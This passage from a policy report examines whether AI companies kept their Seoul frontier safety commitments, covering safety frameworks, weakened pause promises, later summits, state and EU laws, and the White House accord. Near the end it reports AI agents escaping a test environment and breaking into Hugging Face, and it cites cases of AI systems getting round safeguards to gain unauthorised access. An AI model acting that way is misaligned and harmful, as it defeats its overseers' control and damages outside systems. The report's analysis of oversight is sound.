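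Zhipu had reason to be careful, since by its own figures, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws. That was slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. Zhipu gave selected partners access first and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu also acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. For an open model, the tests before release therefore matter most, because the developer cannot recall it afterwards.

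Zhipu, which had no published framework two months earlier, did roughly what paragraphs I and IV describe. But without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell what test result would have led it to withhold the weights altogether.

Bodies linked to the US and Chinese governments also tested Zhipu's models for dangerous capabilities, and did not need a Seoul framework to do so. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in November 2025 a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. The institute was concerned partly about how often people without expertise could get complete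 attack code.

### How the existing frameworks changed

All twelve frameworks include a procedure for updates, but METR's December index gives an update date for only four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It omits a July 2025 revision by Meta that the Future of Life Institute found, so at least five of the twelve companies updated their frameworks after Paris. The index lists no revisions by Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA, though it may have missed some.

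The table below shows how the five companies changed the risks they cover. It draws on METR's two comparisons and the institute's index.

| Company | Versions after the Paris summit | Risks covered in March 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | seven by mid-2026, starting in March 2025 | weapons of mass destruction; automated AI research | added cyberattacks, and later manipulation and loss of control, partly in a separate compliance framework |
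| OpenAI | April 2025 | cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; persuasion; autonomous models | dropped persuasion and narrowed weapons to biological and chemical ones |
| Google DeepMind | a third version in 2025, revised in April 2026 | weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research; deception by models | added manipulation and widened deception to misalignment, meaning models that pursue unintended goals |
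| Meta | July 2025 and April 2026 | cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | added loss of control |
| xAI | August 2025 | malicious use; loss of control | none |

Three of the five companies now cover more risks than they did at the time of the summit. Only OpenAI covers fewer.

METR's counts of the nine elements also rose slightly between March and December. Meta gained a testing schedule, which it had lacked at the deadline, and Cohere and NVIDIA also gained elements. METR gives no update date for Cohere's or NVIDIA's framework, so it may have read the same text more generously the second time.

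xAI made the most visible change, because it started with a draft. It had promised an updated version within three months, but the final version carries the date 20 August 2025. That was about three months late, and more than a month after xAI had released Grok 4. METR found that the final version had gained conditions for halting deployment and arrangements for accountability, but had lost its testing schedule. It still contained no conditions for halting development.

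The final framework is more specific about the harms xAI wants to avoid. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI defines catastrophic misuse as an event that poses a real risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. xAI sets a numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks, which it measures with questions developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The framework also describes safety training and filters, but does not specify which of them a model must have when it crosses a threshold.

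The final version of xAI's framework kept the draft's optional wording, changing "could be used" to "may utilize". The institute's reviewers found no body at xAI with defined authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and judged the thresholds effectively non-binding. By June 2026 xAI had not updated the framework again.

### The weakened promises to pause

In the same index, the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risks, and Axios noted that several members of its seven-person review panel share its concerns. The grades therefore reflect a particular view of AI. The finding about pauses depends less on the institute's judgment, because readers can compare the old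 and new wording of the promises for at least some of the companies.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the risk-score limits from its framework. Under the first version, which METR quotes, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score was "medium" or below after mitigations, and could continue developing it only if the score was "high" or below. OpenAI now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a matter of judgment.

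OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards because of risks from other companies' models. According to the institute, OpenAI may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's.

Anthropic changed its promise in February 2026, in the third version of its policy. One of the institute's reviewers described the change as a retreat, in which a commitment to pause unilaterally became a "consideration" of pausing that depends on competitors. Under a later version from April, Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of its rivals. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve, but no outsider has a say.

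The institute gives less detail about Google and Meta. Its reviewers judged that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, although the framework already had a clause about competitors' behaviour before the Paris summit. In early 2025 Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and could not be made safe. The institute reports that Meta has since backslid on this promise but does not quote the new wording, so the evidence is weakest for Meta.

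In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to go ahead with a model above its thresholds, with no exception for when competitors do so. A company that reserves the right to continue above a threshold because its rivals are doing so has replaced that commitment with a weaker one.

The companies have a possible defence in paragraph II, which lets them base thresholds on any relevant risk factors. A company could set its threshold by how much risk its model adds to that from models already on the market. OpenAI's clause fits this reading because it does not allow the overall risk to increase. But each company's threshold would then depend on the riskiest models other developers had already released, and could rise as those models became more dangerous.

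There is also a serious argument for making a pause conditional. If only the more careful developers stop, the less careful ones may end up with the most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three made this conditional on companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms. But the companies could have made the same argument in May 2024, when they agreed to paragraph IV without any such condition.

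The clause that allows explained changes covers some of these revisions. It plainly allows a company to use different tests or redraw its thresholds, so OpenAI's revision can be defended. Anthropic's is harder to defend because the company promises only to consider a pause. The clause lets a company change its approach to paragraph IV, which is different from dropping the commitment not to proceed.

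The institute found weaker promises in the text of the frameworks, but a company breaks paragraph IV in practice only when it goes ahead with a model it should have stopped. The looser wording does make such a breach harder to prove. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI similarly found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether companies had kept them.

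### Why the new frameworks stopped

The deadline fell on the day the Paris summit opened, so the dates alone cannot show whether companies stopped publishing because governments had changed their priorities or because the deadline had passed. It is also plausible that nearly every willing company had already published, or that the remaining companies had found other routes.

After the summit, NVIDIA published its first framework, xAI finished its draft, and Google and Meta covered more risks. This suggests the summit's new agenda did not put companies off, since those that had already started should have lost interest too. The agenda could better explain why companies weakened their promises to pause, since governments had stopped asking about them. But the companies made those changes at different times over more than a year, and the new clauses refer to competitors. Better evidence that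 the agenda had an effect would be drafts that companies abandoned in the spring of 2025, or staff accounts of managers citing the summit as a reason to stop.

If the deadline was the main cause, a new deadline should produce another burst of publications. Something like this happened in 2026, when the institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as compliance dates under American and European rules approached. Anthropic's compliance framework and the new versions from Meta and Google all date from March and April 2026. These publications only partly support the explanation, because companies may respond to a legal duty but ignore a voluntary date. A better test would be a second voluntary deadline for the signatories that had published nothing. If several of them met it, the lack of a deadline was probably why they had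 not published before, whereas if none did, they were probably unwilling.

The Abu Dhabi companies G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the same text, had the same home government and faced the same deadline, but only G42 published a framework, which SaferAI helped it write. Politics at the summit cannot explain the difference. G42's willingness and the help it received may explain it, although this is a single pair of companies.

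The remaining companies could also have asked METR for help. It published sample frameworks, including one for developers whose models had not reached the frontier, and offered to talk to companies interested in writing their own. Because this help was available to companies that lacked expertise, unwillingness is a more likely reason that they did not publish a framework.

The last explanation fits China best. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The companies, among them Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including through red-teaming. In July 2025, five more companies joined an updated version, in which the signatories also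 promised to better assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

The Future of Life Institute lists Zhipu among the companies that signed the Chinese commitments, which gave it another way to show that it took safety seriously. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025. The Chinese commitments predate the Paris summit by two months, so the summit's agenda cannot have prompted them. They are also a weak substitute. They include setting baselines for risk, but Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all signed without publishing frameworks, and one of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as generic.

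In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research organisation, and Concordia AI published a more detailed framework in July 2025, which they hoped other developers would copy. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and it covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but has not published the results. Neither the Laboratory nor DeepSeek was a Seoul signatory. Testing for dangerous capabilities therefore kept spreading in 2025, at least in China, after the Seoul commitments had stopped bringing it to new companies.

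The other three companies without a framework are American, French and Emirati, so the Chinese route does not explain their silence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may partly explain Mistral's, because Mistral signed it and developers who sign promise to write a similar framework. If companies had privately submitted test results or frameworks to regulators or industry bodies, that would show they had moved to another route rather than stopped.

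The slowdown happened mostly because the deadline had passed and few willing companies were left. The industry commitments probably explain part of the Chinese gap. There is little sign that the summit's emphasis on investment discouraged signatories. The governments at Paris contributed to the slowdown mainly by not setting a second deadline.

### What a review in Paris might have changed

If the French hosts had asked each signatory to present its framework, published a list of gaps and set a new deadline for closing them, the effect would have varied considerably between companies.

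Mistral would probably have published something. It was the host country's only signatory, and it later signed the EU code, which suggests that it responds to requests from governments. The result might have been as thin as Cohere's framework, because Mistral believes customers should choose their own safety controls.

The Technology Innovation Institute had a fair chance of following G42, especially if someone had offered it similar help. Inflection AI might have published a short document, since its co-founder had said he looked forward to discussing its framework in France. Neither action would have mattered much for safety unless the company was building models near the frontier.

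Zhipu is harder to judge. Unlike Mistral and xAI, it completed the Future of Life Institute's survey, and its chief executive signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. That suggests some willingness to engage with outsiders. But Zhipu already had the Chinese commitments to point to, and might have objected to scrutiny by foreign governments. The most valuable result of a review would have been a published threshold for cyberattacks, which outsiders could have used to judge the delay of GLM-5.3. For MiniMax and 01.AI, which had joined three days before the summit, a review could have done little more than set a date, and it is unclear how they would have responded.

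xAI would have faced two simple questions in Paris: which models its draft applied to, and when the final version would be ready. A date agreed in front of other governments might have brought the framework out before Grok 4. It would probably not have made the commitments much firmer, since xAI kept its optional wording even after critics had complained about it.

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA could have gained the most from a review of quality. All three had engaged with the commitments but still lacked capability thresholds at the end of 2025. Naver already had a testing schedule and conditions for halting deployment, so adding thresholds would have been a fairly small change. Cohere would have had to rethink its focus on business customers. IBM and Samsung needed only a ruling on whether the commitments covered their models, which a reviewer could have given in a day.

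Magic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already had most of what the commitments required. A reviewer might have asked Amazon for conditions for halting development, since METR found none in either of its comparisons. A reviewer might also have asked Magic when it would start its full set of dangerous capability tests.

On this estimate, a review in Paris might have led to two or three more frameworks and improved those of perhaps three or four other companies. It could have done little about the weakened pause promises, because OpenAI and Anthropic changed theirs after the summit. To affect those, reviewers would have had to return at later summits, compare each new version with the old one and ask the companies to defend any changes in public.

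## What the New Delhi summit and later plans added

Governments had another chance to question the companies a year after Paris, at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, according to Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a round table of chief executives. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the week, says the executives' talks with Indian leaders were about investment, joint research and supply chains.

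At the New Delhi summit, India announced a new voluntary pledge by AI companies. The pledge followed the Seoul format, with a deadline at the next summit, but it did not concern severe risks. The governments' declaration did not mention the Seoul commitments.

### The two pledges

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that thirteen developers signed. Eleven are known by name: seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, Gnani AI, BharatGen and Soket AI).

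The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) quotes the pledges at length. In the first, companies promise to improve analysis of how people around the world use AI for economic purposes. By the next summit, they will publish statistics from anonymised and aggregated usage data, either themselves or by contributing to international efforts. The statistics should help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills.

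In the second pledge, companies promise to test how well their models work in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and to work with local partners on tests for languages that are underrepresented in existing ones. They can choose the tools, the benchmarks and which models to test. The pledge has no deadline.

The table compares the two sets of promises, using the New Delhi pledges as The Indian Express reported them.

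| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | New Delhi commitments, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | severe risks from the most capable models | economic use of AI; performance across languages and cultures |
| Deadline | safety frameworks by the Paris summit | usage statistics by the next summit; no date for language tests |
| Thresholds | each company sets its own and promises not to go ahead above them | none |
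| Testing for severe harm | risk assessment before deployment, and during training "as appropriate" | none |
| Reviewer | none named | none named |
| Consequence of a breach | none | none |

The first pledge is fairly easy to check, since a company will either have published statistics by the next summit or not. But a company that contributes its data to an international project may leave no separate figures to inspect. The second pledge is almost impossible to break, because a developer that tests one model in two languages could claim to have kept it.

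The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress on the New Delhi commitments through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, a reporting tool that the OECD launched just before the Paris summit. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes the tool as a common, voluntary structure for disclosure, which the organisation was revising in March 2026. If companies do use a shared format, which the Seoul text lacked, they would be easier to compare, although they would still be reporting on themselves.

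### The companies that signed both

All seven foreign companies named in New Delhi are among the original Seoul signatories listed in AGORA's copy of the text, and all seven had published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories without a framework. None of the six is among the eleven named companies, although the six could include one or both of the unidentified companies.

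The New Delhi deadline is therefore a poor test of whether a second deadline would have prompted the late companies to act. It concerns a different task, and the companies known to have accepted it had met the first deadline.

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported for Fortune that Mistral AI's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech on the danger of depending on foreign suppliers who can switch their AI off. Mensch argued that every organisation that runs AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". The organisers could, for example, have asked when Mistral itself would stop developing or deploying a model. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text required the company to explain this, and its framework was by then a year overdue.

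The Seoul commitments have no expiry date, and signing in New Delhi did not release any company from them. The seven companies now have two sets of voluntary commitments, and only the New Delhi set has a deadline that has not yet passed.

### Whether language tests spread dangerous capability testing

Language tests are useful, but existing ones have well-documented weaknesses. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey that found some languages with millions of speakers in only one benchmark. Many tests are also translated from English. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so translated health questions may not cover the symptoms and care that concern Indian patients, and a chatbot could pass the test but still give a patient in India bad advice.

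Such a failure can injure people, so language testing is part of safety in the ordinary sense, but it does not usually measure a dangerous capability. A developer wants its model to score as high as possible on medical questions in Tagalog. Thresholds make sense only for tests where a high score is a reason to delay the release, such as a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

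The two kinds of test partly overlap. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language that its developer neglected during safety training. This would be well worth testing, particularly in a country with as many languages as India. But the test would measure the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities, and no company would have to include it, because the second pledge lets companies choose their own benchmarks.

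A better argument for counting the New Delhi pledge is that it reached new developers. At least four companies that had never signed the Seoul commitments agreed to test their models in a structured way and to work with outside experts. A company that has hired evaluators, built datasets and learned to record results will find it easier to add tests for cyberattacks later. This would be a kind of diffusion, but of general testing skills, and the pledge does not commit companies to adding those tests.

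The four may also have had little reason to take it yet. At the summit, Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters that supports 22 Indian languages, and Gnani launched a speech recognition system. The Seoul text covers only frontier models, and a threshold for biological weapons would be pointless for speech recognition. If Indian developers catch up with the leaders, though, they will be building frontier models without having promised to test for severe harm.

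So multilingual testing does not revive the Seoul commitments. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the pledge as a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want outsiders to evaluate models independently of the companies, and companies to publish their own results regularly. They object that when companies do give researchers access, they choose the evaluators themselves. Homewood and colleagues raised the same problem about reviews of safety frameworks.

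### Why India chose these subjects

Vaishnaw told the summit that usage statistics would support policy on jobs and skills while protecting users' privacy. He said the language tests were "especially important for the Global South", where people need AI that works in their own languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that he also called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and wanted human safety and dignity to be central to AI.

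In the Carnegie India essay on the summit process, Nidhi Singh argues that earlier summits dealt mainly with how to develop and govern the most advanced models, while India wanted to discuss how AI, once built, could reach people whom existing technology had served badly. India also wanted to keep AI governance from strengthening the few countries and companies that already controlled the technology.

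This is a fair reason to add new subjects. Most of the countries in New Delhi have no frontier developer to supervise, and a carefully chosen risk threshold does not help a farmer who cannot use a model in her own language. The second pledge responds to a known problem. Bhatia and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report for the finding that AI systems perform unevenly, and especially poorly in languages other than English.

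It is a weaker reason for leaving the old promises out, because the hosts could have asked for language tests and also listed the missing frameworks. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements.

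### The New Delhi declaration

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with its list of endorsers. The text does not mention the Seoul commitments, safety frameworks, thresholds or a review of any company, and does not contain the word "safety". The Paris statement had noted the earlier voluntary commitments in half a sentence.

The declaration names neither the Seoul nor the New Delhi commitments. The closest passage is in the section on "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers recognise the importance of security in AI systems, technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". Read generously, that last phrase could include the Seoul commitments, but it could equally include the New Delhi commitments or a company's own code of conduct. The passage sets no task or date. Forms of the word "voluntary" appear throughout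 the short text, applied to everything from sharing research tools to principles for retraining workers.

The frameworks were already missing from the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials sent to member states on 10 February, which contains the same passage on security word for word. That draft had been revised, so an earlier version may have contained more, but nobody is publicly known to have proposed a sentence on the frameworks.

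Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summit declarations: 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Word counts are a crude measure, because a declaration can mention safety often without asking companies for anything. The Seoul leaders' declaration, for example, only noted the companies' promises. Still, the change in vocabulary fits the change in what governments asked companies to do.

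The ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. Early press reports gave 88 or 89. China and Russia endorsed the text, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the one in Paris. The list includes the home government of every company that originally signed the Seoul commitments. The companies had promised to share confidential details with these governments, all of which accepted a declaration that contained no questions for the companies.

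Broad support for the New Delhi text may have required leaving out firmer demands. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, and the United States might not have signed a text that asked American companies for overdue documents. Singh and colleagues rightly regard the endorsements by Washington and London as a success for Indian diplomacy. But Britain had complained in Paris about a lack of practical clarity on global governance, and the New Delhi text does not appear to address that complaint.

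One outcome of the summit could help testing for dangerous capabilities spread. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared store of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The declaration recognises what appears to be the same project as the "Trusted AI Commons", with tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. Such a collection could give new developers the common tests that the Seoul text lacked. The plan is voluntary so far, and neither description mentions tests for biological, cyber or similar dangers.

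Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to The Asia Group. They intend it to support safety research and training suited to developing countries. New developers could turn to it for help, but it has no role in checking the Seoul signatories.

### A report on evidence

The International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit initiated and Yoshua Bengio leads, is probably the summit series' most durable product on safety. Its 2026 edition, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, found that outside checks on the frameworks have been limited, with no standardised audits. This finding is the closest the series has come to assessing the frameworks.

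But that finding is about the state of knowledge across the whole field, whereas a review would examine one company at a time. The report's experts summarise research and have no right to see a company's test records or question its staff. No government has asked them to decide whether Mistral is late or whether Google ran its tests too late.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works in a similar way. Its scientists assess the evidence on warming and how to reduce it, but they do not decide whether a particular country has kept its promises, so a government can accept everything in the panel's reports without admitting a failure of its own.

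It makes some sense to keep reviewing the evidence separate from grading companies. Experts who did both might find it harder to get information from companies, and governments might argue over the grades instead of reading the evidence. But the report depends on what companies choose to publish, so its next edition will have the same gap unless someone else gets access to unpublished information. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report or address its findings or the shortage of audits.

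### Geneva in June 2027

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In January 2026, the Swiss government said it intended to host, subject to a final decision in New Delhi, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release from the Swiss communications office, BAKOM. President Guy Parmelin announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

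In August 2026, BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gave the planned theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety has therefore returned to the agenda after being absent from the New Delhi declaration. But safe use is largely the responsibility of those who deploy AI, while the Seoul commitments concern what developers do before anyone uses a model.

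The announced agenda does not include a stocktake of the safety frameworks, and no public call to add one is known as of early October 2026. There is still time to add one. The Swiss office describes its priorities as open to new developments, and it plans a series of preparatory events called the "Road to Geneva", where it will consult governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, will help shape the summit as the government's delegate. At CERN, many countries jointly fund and run difficult technical work, so she may be more open than most to giving a small expert staff a permanent task.

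If nothing changes, the New Delhi signatories will be due to give the governments usage statistics at the Geneva summit. The companies that missed the Paris deadline for their frameworks will have no new obligations there, 28 months after that deadline.

### Requests for red lines and an international institution

Two appeals at the United Nations went further than anything on the Swiss agenda. In one, in September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), they wanted the agreement to build on and enforce existing frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments.

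That is the closest any international appeal has come to asking for enforcement of promises like those made in Seoul. By early October 2026, with fewer than three months of the period left, no government had announced such an agreement.

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the second appeal, a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. The endorsers cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

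They asked developers for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluations by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold.

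These requests address several of the gaps in the Seoul text, which lets companies judge their own risks and does not require them to involve outsiders. The leaders want independent evaluators to have real access and governments to deal with crossed thresholds. The institution would resemble the international agency that Belfield proposed.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders as urging binding safety measures. They do want such measures, but their statement, made outside the summit series, is a request to begin exploring an institution. It binds nobody, creates no regulator and defines no threshold, and governments would have to negotiate both. Geneva would be an obvious place to take the request further, though the published agenda does not yet include it.

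UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that the next day he asked the General Assembly to work towards a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. In the same debate, President Trump rejected controlling AI through what he called a "globalist scheme" and said his government would watch the technology closely.

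The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22. France may still join, since the statement remains open for endorsement and President Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to do their own audits of AI models. The American refusal looks firmer. Fifteen of the twenty Seoul signatories have their headquarters in the United States, China or France. Without those three governments, a new institution could count on Canada to cooperate on Cohere and the United Arab Emirates to cooperate on G42, but it would have little power over Google, OpenAI or Zhipu.

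## Laws and the White House accord as substitutes for enforcement

The governments at the summits never gave anyone the power to check the Seoul commitments or punish a breach. Legislators in the EU and three American states have since created such powers over developers of the largest models. In September 2026 six of the signatories also promised, in a voluntary agreement at the White House, to let outside auditors test their safeguards. These measures cover the biggest developers fairly well, but several other signatories may be too small to fall under them.

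### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

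A company can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice. The Code's passage on thresholds, which METR reproduces, is firmer than anything in the Seoul text. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Few of the vague thresholds that The Midas Project found in February 2025 would have counted as measurable. Requiring a tier that the model has not yet reached prevents a company from running out of thresholds as its models improve.

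California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to turning the Seoul promise into law. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

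Developers still choose their own thresholds under SB 53, so the attorney general can act against a company that ignores its framework but has much less basis for acting against one whose framework is lax. The law does settle two points from the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, a deadline Google's results would have missed, and they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, the danger that Zach Stein-Perlman thought the critics had overlooked.

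New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the Californian law, with a similar size threshold. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

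Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Crowell & Moring identifies these audits as the distinctive feature of the Illinois rules in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It also reports that California adopted laws in October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. An annual audit could reveal a broken promise that a prosecutor would discover only after an accident.

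California's maximum fine is much smaller than the EU's relative to a company's revenue. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies it covers, those with revenue of $500 million. The EU's maximum is 3% for a company of that size and rises with the company's size. A large developer could easily pay a Californian fine, though it might care more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

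### California sues OpenAI

As of early December 2026, no fines were publicly known under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, the New York law had not taken effect, and the Illinois audits had not begun.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, a Seoul signatory, over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports two claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither that article nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions SB 53, so the suit apparently relies on other laws and may not test that one.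 Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The suit is relevant to the Seoul commitments because part of it concerns promises. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A law against deceptive business practices can therefore hold a company to a statement it made voluntarily. The law also has no computing-power threshold, so a smaller signatory doing business in California could face a similar claim over its published framework. Lawyers might respond to this risk by advising companies to promise less.

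Bonta also had trouble getting information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that he opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. The complaint, quoted there, says the response was "just a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. A summit secretariat without subpoena power would probably have had even more trouble getting records.

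OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations, but the case is the first known attempt to impose consequences on a Seoul signatory over the testing of dangerous models by a body with the power to do so.

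### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). All six companies had made the Seoul commitments. The text fills one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

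1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

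The accord goes further than paragraph VIII of the Seoul text because the accord's signatories promise to give an outsider access. The promise to monitor models for dangerous capabilities may also be new for NVIDIA, whose framework had no capability thresholds.

The accord creates no legal duty. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says only that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring report that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles.

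Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor in Sydney, objected that companies can still "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The wording of the third layer supports her objection, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what they are intended to do. A weak control that works as designed would therefore pass.

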